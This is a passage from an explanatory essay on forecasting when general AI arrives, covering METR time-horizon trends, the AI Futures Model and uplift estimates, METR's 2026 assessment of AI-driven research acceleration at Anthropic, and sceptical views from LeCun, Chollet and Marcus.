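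Some of the apparent acceleration may come from measuring tasks by how long they take humans. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models without assuming that tasks get harder for AI in step with the logarithm of human time. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The best models moved through most of this easier range between GPT-4 in early 2023 and o1 in late 2024, so a trend line that starts in 2023 includes a period when gains were easier.

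On the other hand, forecasts based on the slower long-run trend soon looked too low. Cotra, who now works at METR, writes in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that the trend from 2019 to 2025 pointed to a 50% horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. In February, METR's central estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was already 12 hours. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis from early 2026, put growth at about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024, but forecast a slowdown in 2026 or 2027. Much of the recent gain came from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes. Companies could increase spending on it very fast only while it made up a small part of their computing budgets. The 3.6-month doubling time in November shows no slowdown yet.

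There is even less agreement about how long a horizon AI must reach. In early 2026, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project thought an Automated Coder would need an 80% horizon of about 125 years on METR's scale, while his colleague Daniel Kokotajlo said three years and later one. One reason to set a high target is the gap between benchmark tasks and real work. A physicist commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement of its model argued for a lower target. He reasoned that an engineer who spends a quarter of a 40-year career on programming does only ten years of it, so an AI that is reliable at ten-year tasks has already passed any human. Moving the target from one year to 125 adds seven doublings, which take 28 months at the fast rate and 49 at the slow one.

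### Faster-than-exponential growth

All these calculations assume a constant doubling time. The AI Futures Project argues that the doubling time should shrink, because an AI that beats people at tasks of every length has an infinite time horizon, and a horizon that doubles at a fixed rate never becomes infinite.

Kokotajlo illustrates the idea with two straight lines, one for an AI's progress on a project and one for a person's. Suppose the AI starts 10 points ahead because it knows more, but then progresses more slowly than the person, who gains one point an hour. If the AI gains half a point an hour, the person catches up after 20 hours, which is the AI's time horizon. At 0.75 points an hour the horizon is 40 hours, at 0.9 it is 100, and at 0.99 it is 1,000. At one point an hour the person never catches up. Steady improvement in the AI's working speed therefore makes its horizon grow faster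 and faster.

The physicist replied that progress on a problem usually slows with time for both people and machines, and that chess programs kept improving steadily long after they had beaten every human. Kokotajlo agreed that straight lines were too simple but said that bending them did not change the general result. Both positions fit the past data fairly easily because the curves differ mainly at horizons that nobody has measured well.

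If every doubling of the horizon takes four months, the 9.3 doublings needed to reach a working year take 37 months. If the first doubling takes four months and each one after that takes 10% less time than the one before, they take 25 months, and the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months.

The forecast published with the *AI 2027* scenario in April 2025 gave substantial weight to a curve of this kind. In *A Deep Critique of AI 2027's Bad Timeline Models* (2025), titotal objected that the curve had little evidence behind it and fitted METR's earlier measurements poorly, and worried that the amount of detail made rough guesses look like rigorous research. The curve also makes the forecast depend very little on what AI can do today. In the example above, starting from a horizon of eleven seconds instead of three hours delays the working-year milestone by only ten months, compared with 40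 months under ordinary exponential growth, so the date comes mostly from the assumed shape of the curve.

Lifland acknowledged errors in the model and corrected them. According to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, he moved his median for Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) from 2031 to 2033 in July 2025, partly because of the corrections. The two versions of the original model had given 2027 and 2028 for a superhuman coder, a slightly stronger milestone than the Automated Coder. Lifland's own median was later, at 2030, because he suspected that the model was missing something. The group still thinks faster-than-exponential growth is likely, but its next model has a setting that turns off this assumption so that sceptics can see what difference it makes.

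### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project released that model in December 2025. It tracks effective compute, which combines the computing power used to train an AI with the efficiency of the training methods. If a new method gets the same performance from half the computing power, effective compute doubles without any new chips.

The calculation runs in a loop. As effective compute rises, AI agents take over a larger share of coding tasks, and researchers can set up experiments faster. Experiments also need computing power, so if the number of chips stays the same, each extra programmer, human or AI, adds less than the one before. AI also improves at "research taste", the model's term for choosing which experiments to run and learning from the results, so each experiment produces more progress. Faster research then improves training methods, which raises effective compute again. But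 improvements get harder to find as research advances, so progress can speed up or taper off, depending on which effect is stronger.

Each forecaster enters a range for every uncertain quantity, and the computer runs the loop many times with different values to produce a spread of dates. In August 2026 the group added the time needed to train a new AI after researchers find a better method, which made very fast takeoffs less likely. The model still leaves out AI's help with designing and making chips, and it doesn't treat training data separately.

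The loop depends on an estimate of how much effective compute an Automated Coder requires. The model originally based this estimate on METR's time horizons. Lifland and colleagues came to consider this method weak, because nobody knows what horizon is long enough for an Automated Coder, or whether any finite horizon is. In August 2026 they added two alternatives.

One method uses the revenue of the leading AI company. The forecasters relate revenue to the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks, and guess how much a company would earn when it first had an Automated Coder. Revenue has grown about tenfold for every 15 points on the index, and AI gains roughly 15 points a year, but they expect revenue to grow only five- to sevenfold a year from now on. At sixfold growth, a revenue guess that is ten times too high makes the date 15 months too late. Revenue can also rise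 without AI becoming more capable, for example when a company moves chips from research to serving customers.

The other alternative, and the one they prefer, uses AI's uplift for programmers at AI companies.

### A forecast from three numbers

The uplift method has a simple version that anyone can work out by hand. An uplift of 1x means AI gives no help, so the gain is uplift minus 1. The rule assumes that this gain doubles at a fixed rate until uplift reaches 20x, the level that Kokotajlo associates with an Automated Coder:

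months needed = doubling time × log2(19 / (uplift today − 1))

With an uplift of 2x, today's gain is 1. It has to grow to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings. At five months per doubling, that takes 21 months from August 2026, which gives an arrival date of May 2028. These inputs are Kokotajlo's own medians.

| Uplift in August 2026 | Doubling time of the gain | Months to 20x | Automated Coder arrives |
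|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1x | 5 months | 38 | October 2029 |
| 2x | 5 months | 21 | May 2028 |
| 4x | 3.5 months | 9 | May 2027 |

The full model's median for the required uplift is 32x. Using this instead of 20x would delay the middle date by less than four months, so the choice of threshold matters much less here than it does for time horizons. Today's uplift matters more, and nobody has a good measurement of it. METR's trial with software developers found between 1.04x and 1.2x, but METR thinks this is too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to risk having to work without it. In an Anthropic staff survey of April 2026, the average answer was 4x.

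The doubling time rests largely on the same surveys. Anthropic's staff reported an uplift of 1.25x and, seven months later, 4x. The gain above 1x rose from 0.25 to 3, which is about 3.6 doublings, or one every two months. Lifland and colleagues lengthen this to about 3.5 months because the latest model was further ahead than Anthropic's usual pace would predict. If staff always exaggerate the gain by the same factor, only the starting point is wrong, not the doubling time. If they overstated it threefold, the true uplift was 2x and the last date in the table should be five or six months later. It would be a bigger problem if the exaggeration grew over time, because that would look like faster progress. This could easily happen in surveys taken while a new tool is causing excitement.

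The time-horizon, uplift and revenue methods gave Kokotajlo nearly the same date, which made him slightly more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because one person chose the inputs for all three methods and the results feed into the same model of research. The forecasters say they tried not to look at the results while choosing inputs, but acknowledge that they may have leaned towards their existing views without noticing. Lifland had seen the output of the simple uplift rule before he set his uplift numbers.

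### How the forecasters' dates have moved

The group's published medians moved later during 2025 and earlier during 2026. The table lists forecasts for TED-AI until January 2026 and for the Automated Coder from then on, so dates in its upper half can't be compared directly with dates in its lower half.

| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Main reasons for the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
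| April 2025 | TED-AI | 2028 | 2031 | Starting point, published with *AI 2027* |
| July 2025 | TED-AI | No new figure | 2033 | Corrected model; evidence that AI could slow programmers down |
| August 2025 | TED-AI | End of 2029 | No new figure | Discussion with another forecaster, Ryan Greenblatt |
| November 2025 | TED-AI | 2030 | 2035 | Slower progress than in *AI 2027*; early results from the new model |
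| January 2026 | TED-AI | December 2030 | January 2035 | The finished AI Futures Model |
| January 2026 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | The finished AI Futures Model |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | Faster growth in time horizons; stronger coding agents |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 | Uplift and revenue methods added |

The April 2026 shift came from both new measurements and new judgements. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo shortened his doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 after METR changed its tasks and new models stayed on the faster trend. He also cut the horizon he required from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him. In a plain extrapolation from 3.1 hours, the shorter doubling time brings the date forward by 16 months, and the shorter required horizon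 brings it forward by another six.

In August 2026 Kokotajlo mostly accepted the model's result but moved it one month earlier, because events were moving at about three-quarters of the pace described in *AI 2027*. Lifland moved his later to allow for mistakes in the model and shortages of training data. Their colleague Brendan Halstead, whose median was January 2029, thought the model's forecast was too certain and cut its 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 to 60%. The group moved its dates earlier again in November, after METR's report from inside Anthropic.

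Kokotajlo and Lifland used the same equations and followed the same news, but their forecasts were still more than two years apart in August. They differed far more about how long it might take if progress was slow. Kokotajlo's 90% date was April 2030, about forty years before Lifland's.

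## How much does AI's help with AI research bring the date forward?

Kokotajlo and Lifland's model depends on the feedback loop between better AI and faster AI research. If the loop is strong, general AI could arrive years earlier than a steady trend implies. Forecasters mostly had to guess how strong it was until autumn 2026, when METR's investigation of Anthropic gave them an estimate.

Suppose a milestone is four years away at the old pace. At 1.3x that pace the wait is 37 months, at 2x it is 24, and at 3x it is 16. If the pace starts at 2x and doubles every year, the wait is 15 months, so a smaller speed-up that keeps growing can shorten the wait more than a larger constant one. Some of the gain is already in the trend lines, so a forecaster who extends the time horizons of 2026 models and then halves the wait because AI is speeding up research counts that part of the gain twice.

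### From faster researchers to faster progress

A team might spend half of a ten-day project thinking and coding, and the other half waiting for experiments to finish. If AI made the thinking and coding seven times as fast, the project would take 5.7 days, a speed-up of 1.75x. Even infinitely fast researchers could not finish it in under five days without more chips. A reader of a post by Thomas Kwa of METR made a similar point about programming. If other work takes up half of people's time and nothing can replace it, faster coding can at most double their output.

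Real research is more flexible than this. A team that is short of chips can think harder about which experiments to run, or try ideas on smaller models first. In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026), the blogger Karthik Tadepalli ran several numbers through a model of AI research built by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. In the model, making every researcher seven times as fast made overall progress about 1.6 times as fast. Making them 1.3 times as fast made progress only 1.10 to 1.12 times as fast.

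It is hard to separate the effect of better AI from the effect of more chips. In September OpenAI reported that its researchers were each running more experiments than ever, but its supply of computing power had also grown significantly. The company expects the tasks that AI does worst to take up a growing share of researchers' effort. These can be quite ordinary tasks, such as writing the code that serves finished models to users. In November OpenAI put its agents' success rate at only 25% for that task, compared with 79% for monitoring training runs.

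Nobody has yet seen what happens when a company has far more research talent than chips. In *My AI Opinions* (Astral Codex Ten, June 2026), Scott Alexander calls this one of the biggest unknowns in his forecast. He thinks the feedback loop of AI speeding up AI research could die out for lack of computing power, or progress could accelerate very sharply.

### What METR found inside Anthropic

METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. A week later it published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which Mowshowitz quotes at length in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI building better AI). Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models and data on training compute, the efficiency of its methods, headcount, staff surveys and spending on AI agents. METR also interviewed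 about 15 key employees. In a few cases Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive to share.

METR used Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index to compare how fast the company's models gained points before and after October 2025. The later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At the later rate, the models gain roughly as many points in one year as they would have in two years at the earlier rate.

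Unreleased models make a good deal of difference to estimates of the speed-up. Mowshowitz notes that someone looking only at public models could argue that Anthropic made a single jump with Claude Mythos Preview and otherwise kept to its old pace. Anthropic had put the speed-up at 1.7x in the technical document for its model Haiku 5.5. METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), a Spanish-language news report.

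METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by 1.3x or 3x. It attributed perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Staff said that AI helped mainly as an assistant rather than by working alone. If AI accounts for 80% of the gain in a 1.9x speed-up, its own contribution is about 1.7x, the figure Lifland and colleagues use. Across METR's wider range, the same share gives 1.24x to 2.6x.

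Anthropic's employees gave much higher numbers. In informal polls on the company's chat system, they reported working up to 12 times as fast with the latest internal model. That was double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and one person's gain is not the whole company's. In May, METR had criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its sample size, coarse questions and framing.

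AI can also speed up a task by more than it raises the value of the work. In a survey of technical workers, METR gives the example of a researcher who uses AI to build an interactive dashboard for some data. The dashboard would have taken far longer without AI, but it isn't very important to the project.

METR's estimate relies on an index of tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate how much the models have improved. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make a normal pace afterwards look fast. METR saw no significant bottleneck that would prevent further progress in the next 12 months, but it changed its mind several times during the investigation and has little confidence in its current view.

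Anthropic redacted some of the evidence in METR's report of about 100 pages, including the analysis of bottlenecks. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the cuts in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), arguing that the details were commercially sensitive and might show other companies how to go faster. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it access to their models, and its team disagreed about parts of the assessment. Readers can use the published scores to debate the 1.9x figure, but they have to trust METR on the 80% share.

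Anthropic also tracks how much of its research AI carries out. Its R&D Automation Index has six levels, from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL4, AI "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. It had not reached full autonomy in any area. These shares don't directly measure how much faster research is going, because the tasks that slow research the most may be among the other 74%. Anthropic acknowledges the risk in using AI to evaluate work that AI produced.

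Anthropic's safety policy also includes a threshold based on the pace of research. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) quotes the threshold, which applies if the company observes or expects progress at double the rate it would see without significant help from AI, and if automated research could plausibly explain much of the doubling. After reading METR's report, Cotra thought Anthropic had already crossed this threshold.

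### How forecasters reacted

The AI Futures Project published new forecasts on 10 November, five days after METR's report. Lifland and colleagues wrote that METR's result was unlikely under their model. Even with Kokotajlo's inputs, the most aggressive in the group, the model had given less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7x in November 2026. In August Kokotajlo had given a 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029. The whole group now expects one in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows progress, and they give TED-AI a 35% to 65% chance of arriving by the end of that year.

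They tried several ways of calculating the date.

| Method | What it assumes | Superhuman AI Researcher arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Research taste | AI keeps improving at its recent pace, with no further acceleration | July or September 2027 |
| Reported uplift | The speed-up that staff report keeps growing exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Automation levels | The shares in Anthropic's index keep changing as they have so far | Late 2027 |
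| Uplift per index point | Each point on the capabilities index adds more uplift than the one before | July or December 2027 |
| Tom Davidson's simple model | Better software alone is enough to keep the feedback loop going | Some time in 2027 |
| AI Futures Model | Only simulated runs with a 1.7x speed-up in November 2026 count | February 2027 |

The dates are close together, but the methods rely heavily on figures from METR and Anthropic, so the dates could easily all be wrong in the same direction. The February 2027 date deserves the least weight. To get it, the forecasters discarded every simulated run that didn't match METR's result. With Kokotajlo's inputs, that leaves fewer than one run in 25, all with assumptions he had thought unlikely in August. When the forecasters also required a speed-up of 1.2x in May, the date moved later. They have some possible explanations for the model's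 error but reached no firm conclusion. The research-taste method is harder to dismiss, because it gives a date in 2027 without assuming that progress speeds up further.

Lifland and colleagues strongly favour a deliberate slowdown, but a partial one might achieve less than it seems to. When OpenAI put extra security restrictions on its Astra models in August, the number of chips assigned to them for reinforcement learning fell by 59% in a week. But OpenAI reported that researchers used more chips on other models, which offset about 85% of the fall.

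Paul Christiano, who helped invent the main technique for training chatbots on human feedback and now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, also changed his forecast. In an interview that Mowshowitz quotes in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, he gave "maybe a 1/3 chance that we have superintelligence within one year" if development doesn't slow down. He attributed the change to AI's recent results in mathematics and computer science and to the reports from METR and Anthropic.

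Christiano thinks AI could soon produce a burst of discoveries in machine learning, as it did in mathematics in October. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports that he called machine learning messier than mathematics and more dependent on computing power, but said it gets far more attention and investment. The dependence on computing power is a serious difference, because a mathematician can usually test an idea by checking a proof, while someone with an idea for training AI often has to wait for an expensive experiment.

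Forecasters had generally expected less. In 2025 METR asked experts and superforecasters how likely it was that effective compute would start growing three times as fast by 2029. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) reports that they gave chances of 8% to 20%. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) gives their medians as only 20.5% and 18% even if AI did better than human researchers at open-ended, month-long projects. METR's result doesn't prove the forecasters wrong, because a threefold acceleration is at the top of its range. Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15x to 1.3x in 2026.

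Mowshowitz takes the possibility of a dramatic 2027 seriously but thinks many people have changed their forecasts too much. In *AI #194* he advises readers to prepare for both a dramatic 2027 and a world that looks mostly normal in 2029.

### Tadepalli's objections

Tadepalli first wrote an explainer that largely agreed with METR. By 22 November he had become uncomfortable with that position, and he now thinks superintelligence in 2027 is unlikely.

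He points out that METR studied only AI research. An AI could outperform every AI researcher and still lack the data it needs to master other fields. Lifland and colleagues treat the step from a Superhuman AI Researcher to TED-AI as one more problem for AI research to solve. People who expect general AI late usually think progress will stall at this step, and METR's report gives them no reason to change their minds. Tadepalli finds such a bottleneck plausible but says he hasn't thought about it enough to take a firm position. The objection weakens the case for TED-AI by the end of 2027 far more than the case for a Superhuman AI Researcher.

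Tadepalli also doubts that AI caused most of the acceleration. METR ruled out faster growth in computing power for training, but not for experiments. In Greenblatt's model, if computing power for experiments grew at twice its trend level, progress would speed up by 1.24x with no change in AI's help. A company also has good reason to give its researchers more chips once they become more productive. Tadepalli therefore expects the extra chips to have mattered about as much as AI's help.

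AI arguably deserves part of the credit for those chips, since its help made them worth using. The distinction between added chips and AI's help still matters for forecasts, because a company can move only so many chips from other uses to experiments, while AI's help may keep growing as the models improve.

Third, he disputes the 12x figure from Anthropic's staff polls. He had earlier used a 7x speedup to explain METR's result, until he worked out what it implied. If AI made each researcher seven times as fast, Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers, or 91% of its computing power for experiments, to losing its best AI models. The 98% fits the rule that making everyone s times as fast is worth about as much as having s² times as many people, because a larger team duplicates work and has to coordinate. A 7x speedup is therefore worth 49 times as many people, so the company could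 lose 48 of every 49 researchers and break even. At 12x, it could lose more than 99% of them.

OpenAI asked 101 of its research staff this kind of question, according to the Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). The median respondent would give up 40% of the team's headcount or 30% of its computing power to keep the best coding agents for three months. By the same rule, a team that would accept a 40% cut in headcount values AI as much as having 1.67 times as many people, which corresponds to an uplift of about 1.3x. Tadepalli thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

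One reviewer of METR's report can see why people might exaggerate how much AI speeds up their work. He wrote his review in eight hours instead of a full working week and could have called that a 5x speed-up, but most of his work doesn't speed up that much. He also suspects that people who say they are 12 times as productive would hesitate to say "1,100% more productive", which means the same thing.

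The two surveys use different baselines. Anthropic's employees compared their work with having no AI, while OpenAI's compared the newest agents with GPT-5.2, a model from late 2025. OpenAI's comparison is more useful for explaining what has changed since October 2025. But it comes from a different company with different models, and people may refuse to give up colleagues for reasons unrelated to output.

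Even on Tadepalli's numbers, some of the acceleration remains unexplained. Multiplying 1.24x from extra computing power by 1.12x from AI's help gives about 1.4x, which is within the range that wouldn't surprise METR but below the 1.5x to 2.8x interval for the benchmark scores. Either Anthropic's researchers get more from AI than OpenAI's do, or computing power for experiments grew even faster, or the index overstates the gain.

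Finally, Tadepalli points to Google DeepMind's progress. Six months earlier, its best public model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, was far behind Anthropic's and OpenAI's. Its new models, Gemini Carbon and Gemini Neon, now compete with theirs, although its published results on research automation look more like OpenAI's than like METR's description of Anthropic. If AI's help were decisive, the company that gets the most from it should be increasing its lead. Tadepalli concedes that DeepMind may still be behind on unreleased models, and a company that is catching up can also copy ideas others have already tested.

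OpenAI's data give his argument some support. By the company's own count, its leading models have gained 16.4 index points a year since August 2025, which is 1.17 times Epoch AI's estimate of 14 for the industry since late 2024. The two periods overlap, so the comparison probably understates any acceleration, but 1.17x is still far below 1.9x.

### Which disagreements could evidence settle?

Anthropic could resolve much of the argument about chips by publishing how fast its computing power for experiments has grown compared with its earlier trend. It could also disclose what question staff answered in its polls and how long they spent on it, as Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asks. Better still, Anthropic could ask its researchers, as OpenAI did, what they would give up to keep their AI models. If they would give up 40% of their colleagues,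 the uplift is about 1.3x; if 90%, it is about 3.2x.

Comparing companies requires scores for unreleased models on a shared index. Anthropic and OpenAI have both called on AI developers to regularly publish measurements of how much AI is speeding up their research.

If the feedback loop is as strong as Lifland and colleagues think, the speed-up in AI research should be well above 2x by the middle of 2027. If Tadepalli is right about chips, the speed-up should level off once computing power for experiments returns to its usual growth. Neither result would show whether an AI that excels at AI research can master other professions. Researchers would have to track its progress on work that is hard to score to find that out. METR has so far found AI weaker at tasks that call for judgement.

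## Why do some experts expect general AI later, or not from current methods?

Tadepalli objected to a 2027 arrival date partly because an AI that outperforms every AI researcher could still be a poor lawyer or manager. Some other sceptics think that language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude, lack an ability that more computing power won't supply. Others point out that AI doesn't learn a job by doing it, or that it improves fastest at work a computer can score. The argument that businesses take decades to adopt new technology is about when AI will change the economy, and it could be right even if general AI arrives soon.

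The mathematics results of 2026 are strong evidence against the claim that language models can't do long, reliable abstract reasoning, but they do little to weaken the other arguments.

### Models of the physical world

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, is the best-known researcher who thinks language models are the wrong route. In a talk transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he says a human-level system needs a model of the world learned from the senses, lasting memory, planning and reasoning. The world model matters most, because it predicts the results of an action. A robot with one could compare the likely results of several movements before making any.

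LeCun thinks AI can't learn such a model from text alone. It would have to learn from video, audio and other noisy data, which language-model developers tend to ignore. In an April 2026 lecture covered by Brown University (2026), he called the industry's bet that language models will reach human-level intelligence "complete BS". In *AI for the Real World*, Gamble asked him whether today's models would lead to human-level intelligence. He answered "Absolutely no", though he said there was a market for them.

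His main evidence is what machines still can't do. Two days after the news that Claude had helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, he pointed out that no car has "level-5" autonomy, the ability to drive anywhere a person could. A 17-year-old learns to drive in about 20 hours, while car companies have billions of hours of driving data. He added that no robot comes close to an eight-year-old. NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) also gives some of the replies, including that the 17-year-old has had 17 years of training and that self-driving cars already carry paying passengers.

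The first reply is good, because a teenager has spent years learning how objects move before learning to drive. The second shows that level 5 is a very strict standard but doesn't explain why the machines need so much more data. LeCun made a similar point about industry at the RAISE Summit, a technology conference. According to French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE* (2026), he said language models could pass the bar exam but were essentially useless with real signals such as those from video sensors.

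The effect of LeCun's argument on a forecast depends on the milestone. If he is right only about robots, HLMI and FAOL will come later, because they include physical work, but an AI that beats professionals at desk work could still come soon. His argument would delay that milestone too only if the lack of a world model also held AI back at desk work. This is plausible, because engineers and managers also have to predict the consequences of their decisions.

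### Learning the rules of something new

François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI series of puzzle tests, argued in *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence* (2025) that large-scale pretraining, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, had "plateaued on true generalization". His ARC Prize Foundation defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can, so a system that knows a great deal but learns slowly doesn't qualify.

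His latest test, ARC-AGI-3, puts an AI into a simple turn-based game with no instructions. The AI has to explore, work out the rules, guess the goal and plan how to reach it. When the test came out in March 2026, Chollet (2026) reported that people could solve all the games and that the best AI systems scored below 1%. According to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*, he also said in advance that any rapid rise in scores would be real progress towards AGI.

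The sceptics' case looked strong that spring. ARC Prize staff reviewed 160 replays of two leading models for *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. In one common failure, the model correctly identified what a single move did but drew the wrong conclusion from it about how the whole game worked. The review predates OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which came out in September.

| Model | Score in the standard set-up | Score with extra software around the model |
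|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.18% | No figure |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | No figure |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | About 30% (estimate) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | Cleared every level |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |

In the standard set-up, a model can carry forward only the notes it writes for itself. OpenAI's software also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many news reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores came from different set-ups. The improvement is still very large when both models use the same set-up. Astra scored 62.7% and Sol 7.8% in the standard set-up. With OpenAI's software, Astra scored 99.9% and Sol roughly 30%, an estimate that the Hacker News commenter intenex quotes from the published scorecard.

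Astra also learned quickly. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares it with about 500 members of the public. On 96% of levels, Astra with OpenAI's software needed fewer moves than the median person who finished the level, and on average it needed about half as many. ARC Prize had expected people to keep needing fewer moves than AI even after AI could solve the games.

Chollet had expected a leading model to need about a year to master the test, but it took six months. Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026) reports that he has brought his forecast for AGI forward. He had warned that the timing would depend on how much companies targeted the test, so some of the improvement could come from practice on similar games. ARC Prize doesn't call GPT-6 Astra AGI, because the games have fixed rules and clear goals, which the real world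 often lacks.

These results weaken LeCun's position too. Astra kept notes in its own shorthand, with entries such as "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west". In a separate trial that let it write programs, it built tools that found routes, handled fights and modelled guards' movements in one maze game. Another of its programs compared its predictions with what happened. This is planning with a world model, though the world is small and orderly. We don't yet know whether a language model could do the same from a camera in a busy kitchen, and LeCun expects that it couldn't.

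### Symbols and rules

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of AI hype, thinks neural networks need to be supplemented with symbols, meaning explicit rules and variables like those in an ordinary computer program. In *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, he returns to a 2025 study by Apple researchers that tested models on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between pegs. The models did well with a few disks but failed with more, although the same simple rule solves the puzzle at any size.

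A model could have learned the rule for solving the Tower of Hanoi and still fail to finish the puzzle. Ten disks take at least 2^10 − 1 = 1,023 moves, so a system that gets each move right 99.9% of the time would complete the whole sequence only 36% of the time. Marcus's criticism still applies, because an ordinary program doesn't make these errors, and a professional who relies on AI for a long calculation cares about that reliability.

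In *On Progress Toward AGI*, gleem quotes Marcus calling it "extraordinarily vindicating" that Astra, an OpenAI product, creates and manipulates symbolic world models. He has a point that problems like the ones Astra faced require symbolic methods. However, Astra made up its notation as it played, which suggests that a language model can acquire such methods without anyone designing a separate system to supply them. If so, the need for symbolic methods won't delay general AI by much.

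The Riemann proof also combines a neural network with symbols. Claude wrote the steps, and Lean, a conventional program, checked them. The first version was far too long for small errors to go unnoticed by luck. *The Strange, Dark Tale Of The Woman Who “Debunked” The Claude-Alpöge Riemann* (Singal, 2026) quotes the organisations behind Lean and its main library as having "full confidence" in the proof. The proof makes it very hard to maintain that language models can't sustain abstract reasoning, at least when a checker catches their mistakes.

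Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, calls the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but says it doesn't mean AGI has arrived. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, guided the work for months, and Marcus thinks current AI could not have done it alone. Singal notes that Alpöge himself gave Claude more of the credit. Marcus is right that an AI that needs an exceptional mathematician's guidance isn't general AI, but we can't infer much from this about how long AI will need such guidance. In August, three months before the proof, Schneier (2026), in *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics*, mentioned an unsuccessful attempt by Claude on the Riemann hypothesis and called AI "nowhere near as capable as experienced academic mathematicians". Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, recalls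 that someone asked him at dinner the night before the announcement whether it would take AI several more years.

### What surveys of researchers add

Many AI researchers shared these doubts in early 2025. In a survey for the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025), 76% of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reports that more than 60% thought symbolic methods would have an important place in any system with human-like reasoning. According to *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*, the survey had 475 respondents, of whom 67% worked in universities and 19% in companies.

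The question behind the 76% figure covered all current approaches, although the figure is often cited as a verdict on language models. It is also hard to say what would prove the majority wrong. Since the survey, companies have relied much more on reinforcement learning, which researchers could see either as more scaling of a current approach or as the new idea that was missing. If general AI arrived in 2030, researchers with either view could say their survey answer had been correct.

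More than half of the researchers in the Cybernews poll thought AGI would take a fundamental breakthrough. This doesn't show that the share of doubters has fallen since 2025, because the two surveys had different respondents and questions. Someone who thinks scaling won't be enough may still expect a series of ordinary improvements, rather than a breakthrough, to lead to AGI.

General AI could still arrive soon even if it needs a breakthrough. A reader's comment on *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy* quotes a rough guess by Kokotajlo that there is perhaps an 8% chance each year of a breakthrough that would lead to superhuman coders within a year or two. At that rate, the chance of at least one such breakthrough is 34% within five years and 57% within ten. For a forecaster who thinks 2% is more realistic, the chances are 10% and 18%. The survey answers don't include a yearly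 chance of a breakthrough, so nobody can convert them into an arrival date for general AI.

### Learning on the job

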